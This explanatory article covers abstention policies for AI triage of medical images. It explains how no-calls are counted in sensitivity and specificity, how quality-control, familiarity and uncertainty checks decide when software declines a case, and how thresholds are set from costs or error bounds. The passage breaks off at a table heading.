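# Abstention policies for AI triage in medicine: setting thresholds in advance and re-verifying them after scanner, stain or software changes

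## What an abstention policy is and how its results are counted

Hospitals and screening programmes use artificial intelligence (AI) software to sort medical images such as mammograms, chest X-rays, CT scans and digitised microscope slides of tissue. The software computes a score for each case, and a fixed rule turns the score into an action. Under the simplest rule, the AI either clears a case, reporting no sign of the disease, or flags it as suspicious. An abstention policy adds a third outcome, in which the AI gives no result because it cannot support one. The policy must also set the boundaries between the outcomes and specify who reviews the cases left without a result.

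Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) argued in *Second opinion needed* that medical software should be able to abstain when it is uncertain, much as doctors ask a colleague about a puzzling case. They noted that four of the most widely cited medical machine-learning models published since 2016 had no way to abstain. Adding an abstention option is not enough, because its thresholds are tied to a particular kind of image. In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) found that an AI tool's recall rate roughly tripled after a software upgrade on the mammography equipment.

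Abstention means that the AI withholds a result. A no-call is the recorded outcome, a case with no AI result. Deferral means passing a case to a human reader, another test or another model for the decision, and escalation means moving it to a faster queue or a more expert reader. These don't always occur together. If the software abstains on a blurred slide and nobody takes over the case, it is a no-call but has not been deferred. If a head scan moves up the queue because the AI flagged a possible bleed, it has been escalated without any abstention.

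Computer scientists make a similar distinction. *ConfTriage* (2026), a paper on a triage system for lung nodules on CT, separates selective classification, the theory of classifiers that may abstain, from learning to defer, which extends the theory to systems that route a case to an expert.

### Three uses of triage, and what an error costs in each

The mildest use is reordering a worklist, the queue of images waiting for a radiologist. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a separate device class for this software. FDA's *Product Classification* limits it to prioritising images and notifying clinicians; the software may pass on nothing else from its analysis. A radiologist still reads every image, so errors affect how long patients wait. A patient whose bleed the AI misses waits their ordinary turn, or somewhat longer if other cases have moved ahead. A false alarm pushes other patients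 back. The regulation behind the class, reproduced in FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software*, calls for evidence of effective triage, such as improved time to review.

In a second use, the AI replaces a reader or is added as an extra one. Many European breast screening programmes have two people read each mammogram. In the British programme, according to *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, arbitration settles disagreements, and some centres also send every proposed recall to arbitration. The UK has 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs, which explains the interest in using software for one of the two readings. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, on the Norwegian programme, describes full and partial replacement of a reader.

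If the AI replaces one of two human readers and misses a cancer, only one human is left to catch it. If it is added to two human readers, its misses leave detection no worse than before, provided the humans read as carefully as they did without it. However, its false alarms send more cases to the consensus conference and may lead to more healthy women being recalled. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* gives an example of each design. In the Swedish MASAI trial, the software sent low- and intermediate-risk examinations to one reader and high-risk ones to two. In ScreenTrustCAD, examinations above a preset risk score went to the consensus conference even when neither radiologist had flagged them.

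The third use is clearing cases with no human read, often under the name "rule-out". The attraction is arithmetical. More than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, as *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* points out, so radiologists spend nearly all their screening time on normal images. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, discuss a retrospective Norwegian study of 30,724 examinations in which the AI would read first and only high-risk examinations would go on to a radiologist. Human reading would fall by about 70%, and the scheme would miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. (Giving every examination one human reader instead of two saves only half the readings, so a 70% cut implies that many images reach no human at all.)

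For chest X-rays, *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* reports that software sorted an average of 42.3% of images on its own. The share ranged from 15.0% to 99.8%, depending largely on whether the sample came from a natural population or from patients at raised risk. Here, a missed case does more harm than a false alarm. After a false alarm, a human reads an image that a human would have read anyway, but after a missed case, the patient is told that all is well and nobody looks again until symptoms appear or the next examination is due.

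### From score to operating point

A score ranks cases by how suspicious they are, often on a scale from 0 to 1 or 0 to 100. A score of 80 does not have to mean an 80% chance of disease. A threshold is the score at which the system's action changes. With two thresholds, the system can abstain on scores between them. For example, it might clear everything below 20, flag everything above 70 and decline the rest. Other systems compute a separate measure of confidence. Kompa and colleagues write the general form with two functions, a model *f* that makes the prediction and a selection function *g* that lets the prediction through only if *g*(*x*) exceeds a threshold *h*.

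A threshold's error rates depend on the patients the software is used on. The operating point is the set of error rates, together with the flag rate, that a chosen threshold produces in a given population. It can change even when the threshold in the settings file stays at 70.

### A worked example

Take an invented batch of 1,000 cases, 100 of them diseased, with the following results.

| AI outcome | Diseased | Not diseased | All |
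|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared | 2 | 598 | 600 |
| Flagged | 80 | 70 | 150 |
| No-call | 18 | 232 | 250 |
| All | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Coverage is the share of all cases for which the AI gives a result, here 750 of 1,000, or 75%. Selective risk is the error rate among those 750. The AI missed 2 diseased cases and raised 70 false alarms, so selective risk is 72/750, or 9.6%. In the notation of *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), slightly simplified, *g*(*x*) now equals 1 when the system answers and 0 when it abstains. Coverage is then the average of *g*, φ = E[*g*(*x*)], and selective risk is E[ℓ · *g*(*x*)]/φ, where the loss ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The choice of ℓ matters in medicine. The figure of 9.6% charges the same for a missed cancer as for a false alarm, and nearly all of it is false alarms. (Statisticians also use "coverage" for something else, the frequency with which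 a set of candidate answers contains the true one, and Kompa and colleagues use it that way.)

Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are diseased, here 80/150, or 53.3%. Negative predictive value is the share of cleared cases that are free of disease, here 598/600, or 99.7%. Both depend on how common the disease is. If only 10 of the 1,000 people were diseased and the AI flagged the same proportions of diseased and healthy people as before, it would flag about 8 diseased and 77 healthy people, and the positive predictive value would drop to about 9%.

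Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that test positive, and specificity is the share of disease-free cases that test negative. In terms of true and false positives (TP, FP) and true and false negatives (TN, FN), sensitivity is TP/(TP + FN) and specificity is TN/(TN + FP). Neither formula includes no-calls. FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) states that these measures do not directly apply to a test that can return anything besides positive or negative. Someone therefore has to decide how to count the 18 and the 232, and that decision changes the results substantially.

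| What the analyst does with the no-calls | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Drops them | 80/82 = 97.6% | 598/668 = 89.5% |
| Counts them as not detected (negative) | 80/100 = 80% | 830/900 = 92.2% |
| Counts them as positive | 98/100 = 98% | 598/900 = 66.4% |
| Counts them all as errors (worst case) | 80/100 = 80% | 598/900 = 66.4% |
| Counts them all as safely deferred (best case) | 98/100 = 98% | 830/900 = 92.2% |

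The AI found 80 of the 100 diseased people. A brochure could truthfully report a sensitivity of 97.6%, because excluding the 18 diseased people who received no-calls reduces the denominator to 82. The combined sensitivity of 98% is almost the same, but it is correct only if human readers recognise all 18. If they recognise 15, the combined sensitivity is 95%.

Leaving out no-calls also makes a system's sensitivity look better when it declines more diseased cases it would have missed. Suppose the manufacturer widens the band of declined scores, so that another 100 cases, one of them diseased, move from cleared to no-call. Sensitivity without the no-calls rises to 80/81, or 98.8%, although the AI has found no more patients with the disease and coverage has fallen to 65%. Kompa and colleagues describe a scoring rule that guards against this by giving a penalty of 0 for a right answer, 1 for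 a wrong one and α, between 0 and 1, for an abstention. Leaving out no-calls amounts to setting α to 0, which makes declining every case the best policy.

### Why the counting rule and the whole table belong in print

Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues, writing about medical tests in general in *Diagnostic accuracy studies* (2013), said that the analysis should follow the way clinicians will use the test. In triage, the right rule therefore depends on the use. On a worklist, a no-call that keeps its place in the queue has gained nothing from the AI, so 80% is the fair figure. Where the AI clears cases with no human read, a no-call goes to a radiologist just as a flagged case does, so it makes sense to group the two. Counted that way, 98% of diseased people reach a human, but humans must still read 400 of the 1,000 images, which is reflected in the specificity of 66.4%.

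Their example used real data on CT urography, a scan of the urinary tract, as a test for bladder cancer. About 15% of the results were inconclusive. With those excluded, sensitivity was 94% and specificity was 100%. The authors then counted them as positive, because those patients would have needed a further invasive examination anyway. Sensitivity barely changed, at 95%, but specificity fell to 83% and positive predictive value fell from 99% to 58%, so a reader who checked only sensitivity would have missed both drops.

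Shinkins and colleagues found that only 35% of 1,156 studies, drawn from 22 systematic reviews, reported such results adequately. The FDA guidance calls it inappropriate to discard equivocal results. As one option, it suggests publishing two sets of figures, one counting equivocal results as positive and the other counting them as negative. STARD, the standard checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy, requires authors to state how they handled indeterminate results. EQUATOR Network's *Indeterminate results*, which explains this requirement, mentions frequencies of up to 40%. STARD-AI, a newer version for AI tests, keeps the core principles of the original, according to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*.

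*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends the worst-case count, called "intention to diagnose", to avoid overestimating a test. This is a reasonable safeguard, but Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023), in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, cite work in which it produced substantially biased estimates, as did counting every inconclusive result as positive or every one as negative. No single rule makes up for leaving out the underlying counts. If a report gives all six (three outcomes, each split by true disease status), readers can apply whichever rule fits their local workflow.

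The no-call row should also give the reason for each no-call. Shinkins and colleagues separate invalid results, such as a smear too poor to interpret, from valid ones that fall between clearly positive and clearly negative. Rescanning can often fix a blurred slide, but a sharp slide with a middling score will probably get a similar score again. Shinkins and colleagues would keep the invalid results out of the main table and list them separately with their causes.

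It also matters whether no-calls cluster among the sick. In the invented batch the AI declined 18% of diseased cases and 25.8% of the others, a ratio of 0.70, so a no-call lowers the chance of disease only a little, from 10% to 7.2%. That is still more than twenty times the chance in a cleared case, which is 2 in 600. (A count of 2 is too small to fix a rate closely, which is why the choice of thresholds relies on statistical bounds.)

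### The path from patient to result

In pathology, a laboratory preserves a piece of tissue, slices it thinly, mounts the slices on glass and stains them so that the cell structures show up in colour. A scanner photographs the slide, and acquisition software turns the sensor's readings into an image file. The AI software computes a score from that file, and the thresholds convert the score into cleared, flagged or no-call. A mammogram has fewer steps, with no tissue sample or stain. The X-ray unit passes X-rays through the breast, a detector records the raw image, and acquisition software processes it into the picture that both the radiologist and the AI receive.

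Four kinds of change can affect the cases before the thresholds are applied. A change of stain, such as a new reagent or protocol, alters the slide before it is scanned. A change of scanner, which for mammography means a different X-ray unit or different parts in it, alters how the slide or breast is imaged. When a change in stain, scanner or image processing alters the images while the patients stay the same, the result is an acquisition shift. A prevalence shift starts earlier, with the patients, when the disease becomes more or less common among the cases.

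Acquisition software is the easiest of the four to overlook because the machine looks the same after an update. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* covered 498 machines, most of those in the UK breast screening programme, and found a range of image-processing versions, processing settings and dose levels, along with differences in hardware such as grids and compression paddles. The audit used the technical data stored with each image and did not measure how these differences affect AI scores. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* found similar variety within a single research collection of about 40,000 mammography studies, where one combination of software versions from the manufacturer Hologic accounted for 45.8% of the studies and several others for 2 or 3% each.

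The fourth change is a new version of the AI software. It changes how the software calculates a score from the image file, but leaves the slide and the file unchanged. Hospitals should expect such updates, since manufacturers regularly update AI models after regulators have cleared them, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* notes for mammography.

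## How a system decides not to answer

Triage software can check a case in three ways before it issues a result. A usability check tests whether the image is good enough to read and of a kind the software covers. A familiarity check measures how much the image differs from the model's training images. An uncertainty check estimates how strongly the model's prediction favours one answer over the other. A case that fails any of these checks becomes a no-call.

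### Checking whether the image is usable

The input is the image file and the technical data stored with it. The software can check the specimen type, stain, scanner model and magnification in those data against a list of what the manufacturer has tested. This check fails if the stored data are wrong, as when a technician registers a slide under the wrong stain. Software can also count the images. A screening mammogram normally has four, two views of each breast, so the software can decline an examination with one missing.

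A separate model usually judges the image. It is a neural network, trained on regions that experts have outlined by hand, that works through a slide in small square tiles and labels each pixel as tissue, bare glass or artefact. An artefact is anything that hides or distorts the tissue, such as a fold, an air bubble, a pen mark or an out-of-focus patch. The output is a map of the slide with a percentage for each label, and a fixed rule turns the percentages into an action. *GrandQC* (Weng, Seper and colleagues, 2024) describes an open tool of this kind. *Quality-Control Policies Shape Model Behaviour in Computational Pathology* (Parreño Centeno, Guan and colleagues, 2026) lists several others, including SlideInspect, which gives each slide a traffic-light grade and recommends leaving it alone, rescanning it, remounting it or cutting a new section.

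A workable rule for rejecting slides needs to specify how much artefact is too much and, ideally, account for its location, since a small fold over the only suspicious gland matters more than a large bubble over fat. Rejecting every slide with an artefact could exclude nearly all of them. *GrandQC adaptation as an artificial intelligence tool for quantitative artifact detection* reports a simulated day of quality control in which 97.1% of 544 biopsy slides had some artefact.

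ReachMD's *AI Quality Control Deployment Reshapes Whole-Slide Workflow* (2026), a news report on a study in the *Journal of Pathology Informatics*, describes such a check in daily use at a large cancer centre. The software, AIRAQc, sits between the scanners and the hospital's clinical systems. It uses preset thresholds to send each image to the pathologists or back for rescanning or reprocessing. Before going live, the centre ran the software silently on 4,250 slides from 690 cases. The software reported quality problems in 9% of cases, and human reviewers confirmed 91% of those. On 8% of slides, it found significant defects, mostly blur and missing tissue, that the technicians' usual partial checks would have missed.

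The centre then collected 103,094 images over a month, of which 94,995 remained "after exclusions". ReachMD does not give the reasons for excluding the other 7.9%, so that figure is not a rejection rate. The study also did not measure whether diagnoses improved.

Pathologists at another centre sent back far fewer slides for poor quality, just 29 of 20,635 (0.14%) in a month, according to *An equivalency and efficiency study for one year digital pathology*. Technicians there had already checked about a tenth of the slides. The two centres are not directly comparable, but a more than fifty-fold difference suggests that pathologists can read slides despite many defects that software counts as significant. An AI model may not be able to do the same, and a site can only find out by testing the model it uses.

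Quality control tools also disagree. *Comparative evaluation of whole slide image quality control software*, a 2026 conference abstract from the Digital Pathology Association, compared three tools on 519 slides and found none consistently best. For folds, one tool had the highest sensitivity (0.959), while another had a specificity of 0.969 but missed more folds. One tool found every knife line (a scratch left by the cutting blade) but also reported knife lines on every slide without any, giving it a specificity of zero.

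The quality rule also affects what the AI computes, because removed tiles never reach the model. Parreño Centeno and colleagues built a system, TileNet, that separates the measurement (how much of each tile is tissue, glass or artefact) from the rule (which tiles to keep), so that they could vary the rule on its own. In one experiment, the researchers used a model to detect cancer in lymph nodes from a fixed number of tiles per slide. When they used the background measurement to help choose the tiles, instead of choosing them at random, the area under the curve (AUC) rose from 0.758 to 0.839. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Much of the gain probably came from including fewer tiles of bare glass.

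In a lung cancer experiment, a strict rule against artefacts excluded about 43% of the tiles. When the researchers matched the amount of training data, the rule changed performance only slightly, and the differences depended on the measure used. They conclude that the right rule depends on the task and that the clinical benefit is still unproven. A site that tightens its quality rule has therefore changed its AI system, even if the version number stays the same.

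The worst failure of a usability check does not show in the results. If the software mistakes a pale fragment of tissue for bare glass, no tile from that fragment reaches the model, but the slide still gets a score. In *SCOUT*, Tommasino and Rinaldi (2026) measured how often tissue maps were faulty, counting a map as faulty if it left out more than 2% of the tissue, missed most of any fragment of at least 0.1 mm², or included too much that was not tissue. HEST, a published detector, had an average overlap of 0.979 with the hand-drawn maps, where 1 is identical. Yet 47.8% of case groups (usually all the slides from one patient) contained at least one faulty map.

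The best of the published detectors failed on 38.1% of groups, and Tommasino and Rinaldi's own system, SCOUT, failed on 18.6%. Every published detector failed on at least 56% of the groups stained by immunohistochemistry, which colours one chosen protein and can leave other tissue very pale. They have not checked their definition of a fault against clinical harm, so some of these faults may have been harmless.

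### Checking whether the image is unfamiliar

A sharp, correctly labelled image can still be unlike anything in the training data. It may show a rare tumour, or come from a laboratory that stains much more heavily. A familiarity check looks for these out-of-distribution cases using the numbers the model has computed from the image.

One approach measures distance in feature space. In its later layers, a neural network reduces each image to a list of numbers called features, often several hundred of them, which place the image at a point in a space with as many dimensions. Training images of the same class tend to land close together. The developers record the centre of each cluster, μ, and its covariance matrix, Σ, which describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. For a new image with features z, the software computes the Mahalanobis distance to each centre and keeps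 the smallest:

D(z) = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

With a single feature, the distance is the number of standard deviations between the new image and the average. The software abstains if the distance exceeds a cut-off.

An energy score needs only the model's final outputs. A classifier with two classes first computes a raw number for each, f₁ and f₂, and then converts them into probabilities that add up to 1. The conversion depends only on the difference between the raw numbers and discards their overall size. The energy keeps the size:

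E(x) = −log(exp(f₁) + exp(f₂))

Suppose a model's raw outputs are 8 and 1 for one slide, and 0.5 and −6.5 for another. The difference is 7 in each case, so both slides get a probability of 99.9% for the first class, but their energies are −8.0 and −0.5. Training images tend to produce large raw outputs and therefore low energies, so the second slide looks unfamiliar despite its 99.9% probability.

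Both measures can fail because the network learned features that separate its training classes, and those features may not capture what is new about an image. An image of a tumour type absent from the training data can then fall in the middle of a cluster of training images.

A more basic objection is that the model may be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one. Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) ran prostate cancer software on 179 biopsies chosen for their rare tissue types (*Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*). It got 44 wrong and the rest, about three quarters, right. It also got 14 wrong out of 794 ordinary biopsies from the same laboratory and scanners as its training data. Dolezal, Srisuwananukorn and colleagues (2022) trained a model only on lung slides to distinguish adenocarcinoma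 from squamous cell carcinoma, then tested it on the same two cancer types from other organs (*Uncertainty-Informed Deep Learning Models Enable High-Confidence Predictions for Digital Histopathology*). It correctly classified 98.6% of the squamous cell cancers and 76.3% of the adenocarcinomas.

Declining every unfamiliar image would discard many correct answers. The reason to decline them anyway is that the AI's error rate on such images is unknown, because the tests behind its published sensitivity and specificity did not include them. This reason is strong where the AI clears cases that no human reads, and weaker on a worklist, where a radiologist reads every image.

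### Checking whether the prediction is uncertain

*Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (Pakravan, 2026), a review of brain imaging, explains the two kinds of uncertainty that statisticians distinguish. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data, for example from noise or overlap between conditions, and more training cases do not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's limited training and grows when an image comes from an unfamiliar scanner or shows a rare disease.

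The cheapest measure of uncertainty is the class probability. A disease probability of 0.97 or 0.03 is a firm prediction, and 0.5 is not. Many studies convert the probability p into entropy:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

For a yes-or-no question, a system with an entropy limit declines cases whose probabilities fall in a band centred on 0.5. Entropy is 1 when the probability is 0.5, 0.47 when it is 0.9 and 0.08 when it is 0.99. That band may be in the wrong place for screening. If software flags every case with a probability above 0.05, the cases closest to the threshold have probabilities around 0.05, where entropy is fairly low.

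*Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms* (2025) tested entropy on chest X-rays using DenseNet-121, a standard image network, which gave separate probabilities for an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, fluid within the lungs and consolidation. Correct predictions clustered at low entropy, and wrong ones were more common at high entropy.

*AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a *Scientific Reports* paper that used the same type of network and rule on three public collections. When the software withheld 30% of its predictions on one of them, balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose by 0.07 to 0.09. The project's code repository, *cxr-selective-rejection*, gives a wider range of 0.04 to 0.09.

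The 30% is a share of predictions, not patients, because the software abstains separately on each finding. If it declined 30% of predictions for each of four findings, independently of one another, 76% of X-rays would have at least one no-call (1 − 0.7⁴). The no-calls probably tend to fall on the same X-rays, which would lower that share. Even so, if a radiologist has to open the image for any no-call, the software saves much less work than 70% coverage suggests.

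A well-known weakness of class probabilities is that neural networks often make them too extreme. Pakravan's small study used brain scans from 138 people to identify cocaine use disorder. The model was right 80% of the time, but its confidence in some wrong answers was as high as 95%.

Other methods obtain several predictions for the same image and measure how much they differ. Dolezal and colleagues describe three. A deep ensemble uses several separately trained networks. Monte Carlo dropout runs a single network many times, switching off a random selection of its internal units on each pass. Test-time augmentation runs the network on randomly altered copies of the image. *Benchmarking Uncertainty and its Disentanglement in Multi-label Chest X-Ray Classification* (2026) compared 13 uncertainty methods on chest X-rays.

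Suppose five passes give 0.93, 0.95, 0.94, 0.96 and 0.92 for one slide, and 0.99, 0.98, 0.99, 0.76 and 0.98 for another. Both slides average 0.94, but the standard deviation is 0.01 for the first and 0.09 for the second. With a cut-off on the standard deviation, the system could decline the second slide and accept the first.

Dolezal and colleagues used dropout to estimate uncertainty, with training sets of up to 941 slides from the public Cancer Genome Atlas. Earlier groups had chosen their uncertainty cut-offs after seeing how uncertain the model was on the test slides, which gives an unfair advantage. Dolezal's group set its cut-offs on the training data, then tested them on outside slides from the public CPTAC project and the Mayo Clinic.

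| Collection | Measure | Standard model, all patients | Dropout model, confident predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPTAC | Accuracy | 85.3% | 97.5% |
| CPTAC | Sensitivity | 91.1% | 98.4% |
| CPTAC | Specificity | 79.8% | 96.7% |
| Mayo Clinic | Accuracy | 94.1% | 100% |
| Mayo Clinic | Sensitivity | 82.5% | 100% |
| Mayo Clinic | Specificity | 97.3% | 100% |

The last column excludes the no-calls, which makes the system look better, as it does in any such count. Coverage varied with the amount of training data, from 66% to 100% of patients in the CPTAC collection and from 70.9% to 94.6% at the Mayo Clinic. The benefit also depended on a reasonable balance between the two cancers in the development data. When one was ten times as common as the other, confident predictions did no better than the standard model. Screening is far more imbalanced than that, so these gains may not carry over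 to it.

The team also tested two kinds of image that should get no answer. They first generated synthetic images halfway between the two cancers and added them to the training data with random labels. Models trained this way gave confident predictions for at most 0.8% of such images. The team then ran a lung model on 4,015 tumours of other types, for which either answer would be wrong. The model abstained on 78.5% of them but gave confident answers for the remaining 862. Dropout worked well on borderline images that resembled the training data but much less well on images outside the model's scope, so a site can't rely on it to replace the usability and familiarity checks.

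### Conformal prediction sets

A conformal method uses the model's scores to produce a set of possible answers with a stated error rate. It needs labelled cases that the model did not train on. For each of these, the software computes how badly the case fits its true label, for instance as 1 minus the probability the model gave that label. When a new case arrives, the software computes how badly the case would fit each possible label. It then counts how many of the n labelled cases with that label fitted at least as badly. If this count is k, the label stays in the set when (k + 1)/(n + 1) is greater than the accepted error rate, ε.

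Suppose ε is 10%, there are 99 known cancer slides and 99 known benign slides, and a new slide gets a cancer probability of 0.6. If 30 of the cancer slides fit "cancer" as badly as the new slide does, or worse, the result is (30 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.31. This is above 0.10, so "cancer" stays in the set. If only 4 of the benign slides fit "benign" as badly as the new slide does, or worse, the result is 0.05, and "benign" drops out. The software can then report "cancer", the only label left in the set.

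A set with two labels, benign and cancer, means the method could not rule out either one at the chosen confidence level, so the software abstains. An empty set means the slide fits neither label. Olsson and colleagues note that this typically happens when a case is very different from the training data. Whether a set is empty also depends on the confidence level, 1 − ε. Raising the level can only add labels to a set, so some empty sets become single answers and some single answers become two-label sets.

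Olsson and colleagues tested the method on prostate biopsies from STHLM3, a Swedish screening trial in men aged 50 to 69. They developed the system on 7,788 biopsies from 1,192 men and set aside 837 of these biopsies to calibrate the conformal step. The results below are for 794 further biopsies from the same laboratory and scanners, at a confidence level of 99.9%.

| AI outcome | Cancer | Benign | All |
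|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer "benign" (cleared) | 1 | 315 | 316 |
| Single answer "cancer" (flagged) | 303 | 0 | 303 |
| Both labels (no-call) | 50 | 125 | 175 |
| All | 354 | 440 | 794 |

With the conformal step, the software answered 619 of 794 cases (78% coverage) and got one of them wrong (0.16% selective risk). Without it, the software answered all 794 and made 14 errors, 10 of them missed cancers. The 175 no-calls therefore avoided 13 errors, and each error avoided required 13 or 14 pathologist reads.

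The trade-off was less favourable on the 179 biopsies with rare tissue types. Errors fell from 44 to 3, but the software declined 143 cases, at least 99 of which it would have answered correctly. The 3 errors were 8% of the 36 cases it answered.

The study used much lower confidence levels for grading. Pathologists sort prostate cancers into five grades of aggressiveness and often disagree about the grade. At 67% confidence, the sets left out the correct grade for 28% of the 354 cancers. They included more than one grade for 20% and were empty for 3%. At 80% confidence, the sets left out the correct grade for 18% and were empty for 2%, but they included more than one grade for 43%.

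The error bound holds only if future cases resemble the labelled ones, and Olsson and colleagues found that errors exceeded the promised rate on slides from a different scanner. Even when the bound holds, it limits the average error over all cases, not the error rate among the cases the software answers. Tommasino and Rinaldi make this point about the review flag in SCOUT, which uses a related method to limit the share of case groups that contain a faulty tissue map but get no warning. If the limit is 10% and the system sends 50 of 100 groups for review, 10 of the other 50 could be faulty without exceeding the limit, which is 20% of the accepted groups.

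### The risk-coverage curve

Any of these measures can rank cases from most to least certain, and a risk-coverage curve shows how well the ranking works. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* sets out the calculation. The analyst sorts n test cases by rising uncertainty, takes the k most certain and computes the error rate among them, then repeats this for every k. The curve plots the error rate against coverage, k/n. The area under it summarizes the result in one number, and a smaller area is better.

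In *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, a model classified 1,000 brain scans and got 34 wrong, a risk of 3.4% at full coverage. Ranking the scans at random would keep the risk near 3.4% at any coverage. A perfect ranking would put all 34 errors last, so declining those scans would bring the risk to zero at 96.6% coverage. The study's rule declined 18 scans, 12 of which were errors. That left 22 errors among 982 answers, a risk of 2.24% at 98.2% coverage. A perfect ranking would have brought the risk down to 1.63% at the same coverage.

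A system's error rate can fall as it abstains more, even if it still misses many cases of disease, because the usual error rate counts a miss and a false alarm equally. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* tested a model on images of the digestive tract whose resolution differed from that of the training images. Accuracy rose from 68.3% when the model answered for every image to 85.2% when it answered only for the quarter it was most certain about. Specificity rose from 84.5% to 98.5% and sensitivity from 46.1% to 61.1%, so the model still missed 39% of the abnormal images in that quarter.

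The paper's own figures imply that roughly 18% of the images in that quarter that the model called normal were abnormal, which casts doubt on its conclusion that abstention reliably picks out normal cases. For software that clears cases, the curve should show what share of the cleared cases are diseased. The area under the curve is less useful here because it averages over levels of coverage that no clinic would choose.

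### Why confident errors get through

In the brain scan study, the rule missed 22 of the 34 errors. A stricter cut-off would have caught more, but no cut-off on a confidence measure can guarantee catching them all.

Even if a model's probabilities are perfectly calibrated, meaning they match the true frequencies, 1 in 1,000 of the cases it calls normal with 99.9% confidence will be abnormal. If software clears 100,000 examinations at that level, it can be expected to miss about 100 patients with the disease. Good calibration helps a hospital estimate the number of such errors, but not identify the patients affected.

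The other reason is that these measures rely on the same image and learned features as the prediction. If a small cancer and a harmless growth produce identical features, they also get the same score, distance, energy and entropy, so no cut-off can accept one and decline the other.

Repeated predictions do not solve this. If the training data contained wrong labels for a rare pattern, or if one laboratory's staining happened to correlate with cancer, all the networks in an ensemble can learn the same mistake and agree on it. The calculation also omits any tissue fragment that the software misclassified as bare glass.

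If a developer tightened the cut-off enough to exclude the most confident error in a test set, the software would also decline many cases it would have answered correctly, and the next batch of patients could still contain an error with higher confidence. Finding confident errors requires information from outside the model, such as a reading by someone who has not seen the AI's result, a biopsy, or a cancer that appears before the next screening round. Hospitals therefore have to check a sample of the cases the AI answered, as well as those it declined.

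## Choosing thresholds and fixing them in advance

When a hospital raises the threshold so that the AI clears more cases, humans have fewer images to read, but more patients with the disease go home without anyone having looked at their images. The hospital can choose the threshold by assigning a weight to each kind of error, or by setting a maximum error rate and requiring test results that support it. Either way, it should fix the threshold before the final test, because a threshold picked after seeing the results usually looks better than it is.

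### Setting thresholds from costs

In a 1970 paper, C. K. Chow set out the basic rule for classifiers that may abstain. Suppose the penalty is 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong answer and *d* for an abstention. If the more likely answer has probability *q*, giving it has an expected penalty of 1 − *q*, the probability that it is wrong. The penalty for abstaining is always *d*. The system should therefore answer when 1 − *q* is less than *d*, or equivalently when *q* is greater than 1 − *d*. If the penalty for an abstention is a tenth of that for an error, the system should answer only when *q* is above 90%.

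This version charges the same for a missed cancer as for a false alarm. For triage, let *M* be the cost of clearing a patient who has the disease, *R* the cost of one human read and *p* the patient's probability of disease. Clearing the case has an expected cost of *p* × *M*, and sending it to a human costs *R*. Clearing is the cheaper choice when

*p* < *R* / *M*

If the hospital counts one miss as equal to 500 reads, it should clear cases with a disease probability below 1/500, or 0.2%. This assumes that human readers never miss the disease. If readers would miss it in 20% of the patients who have it, a read prevents only 80% of the misses, and the threshold rises to 0.2%/0.8 = 0.25%.

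Flagging needs its own threshold. Let *W* be the harm to a diseased patient from waiting in the ordinary queue, and *F* the harm to the patients behind when a healthy patient's case is moved to the front. If *p* is the probability of disease, flagging is better than leaving the case in the queue when *p* × *W* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, so the threshold is *F*/(*F* + *W*). If *W* is nine times *F*, it is 10%. With these invented values, the system clears cases below 0.2%, flags cases above 10% and abstains on everything in between.

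The rule works only with calibrated probabilities, and many networks give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. If 0.6% of the cases with a predicted probability of 0.2% actually have the disease, clearing one costs, on average, three times as much as reading it. Calibration is also hard to check at such low probabilities. Among 5,000 cases with a true probability of 0.2%, only about 10 have the disease, so even a large labelled collection gives only a rough estimate.

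The relative values assigned to misses and reads are harder to defend than the arithmetic. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* objects to methods of this kind because these values are difficult to define and, once defined, difficult to justify economically or ethically. That is fair, but a threshold implies a relative value even if nobody states it. For example, a hospital that clears patients with up to a 1% chance of disease is treating a miss as no worse than 100 reads.

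### Setting thresholds from a maximum error rate

A hospital can choose a threshold without assigning numerical weights to outcomes or relying on calibrated probabilities. It states the highest error rate it will accept and tests the threshold on cases with known answers. It must also determine how many cases the test needs.

If a system's true sensitivity is exactly 95%, the chance that it catches *n* diseased cases in a row is 0.95ⁿ, which is 5.1% for 58 cases and 4.8% for 59. A system with a sensitivity below 95% would therefore have less than a 5% chance of catching all 59. Statisticians say that 59 diseased cases with no misses support a sensitivity of at least 95% with 95% confidence.

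To show that a rate is at least τ, with an accepted chance δ of wrongly concluding so, a developer needs ln δ / ln τ cases, rounded up, with no errors among them. *OraRefer* (2026), a paper on screening for mouth cancer from photographs, uses this formula to show that guaranteeing 90% sensitivity requires at least 29 patients with the disease. For negative predictive value, the same formula gives the number of cleared cases needed. If the test turns up an error, the developer needs more cases to support the same claim.

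| Claim, with 95% confidence | Cases to count | Number needed with no errors | Number needed with one error |
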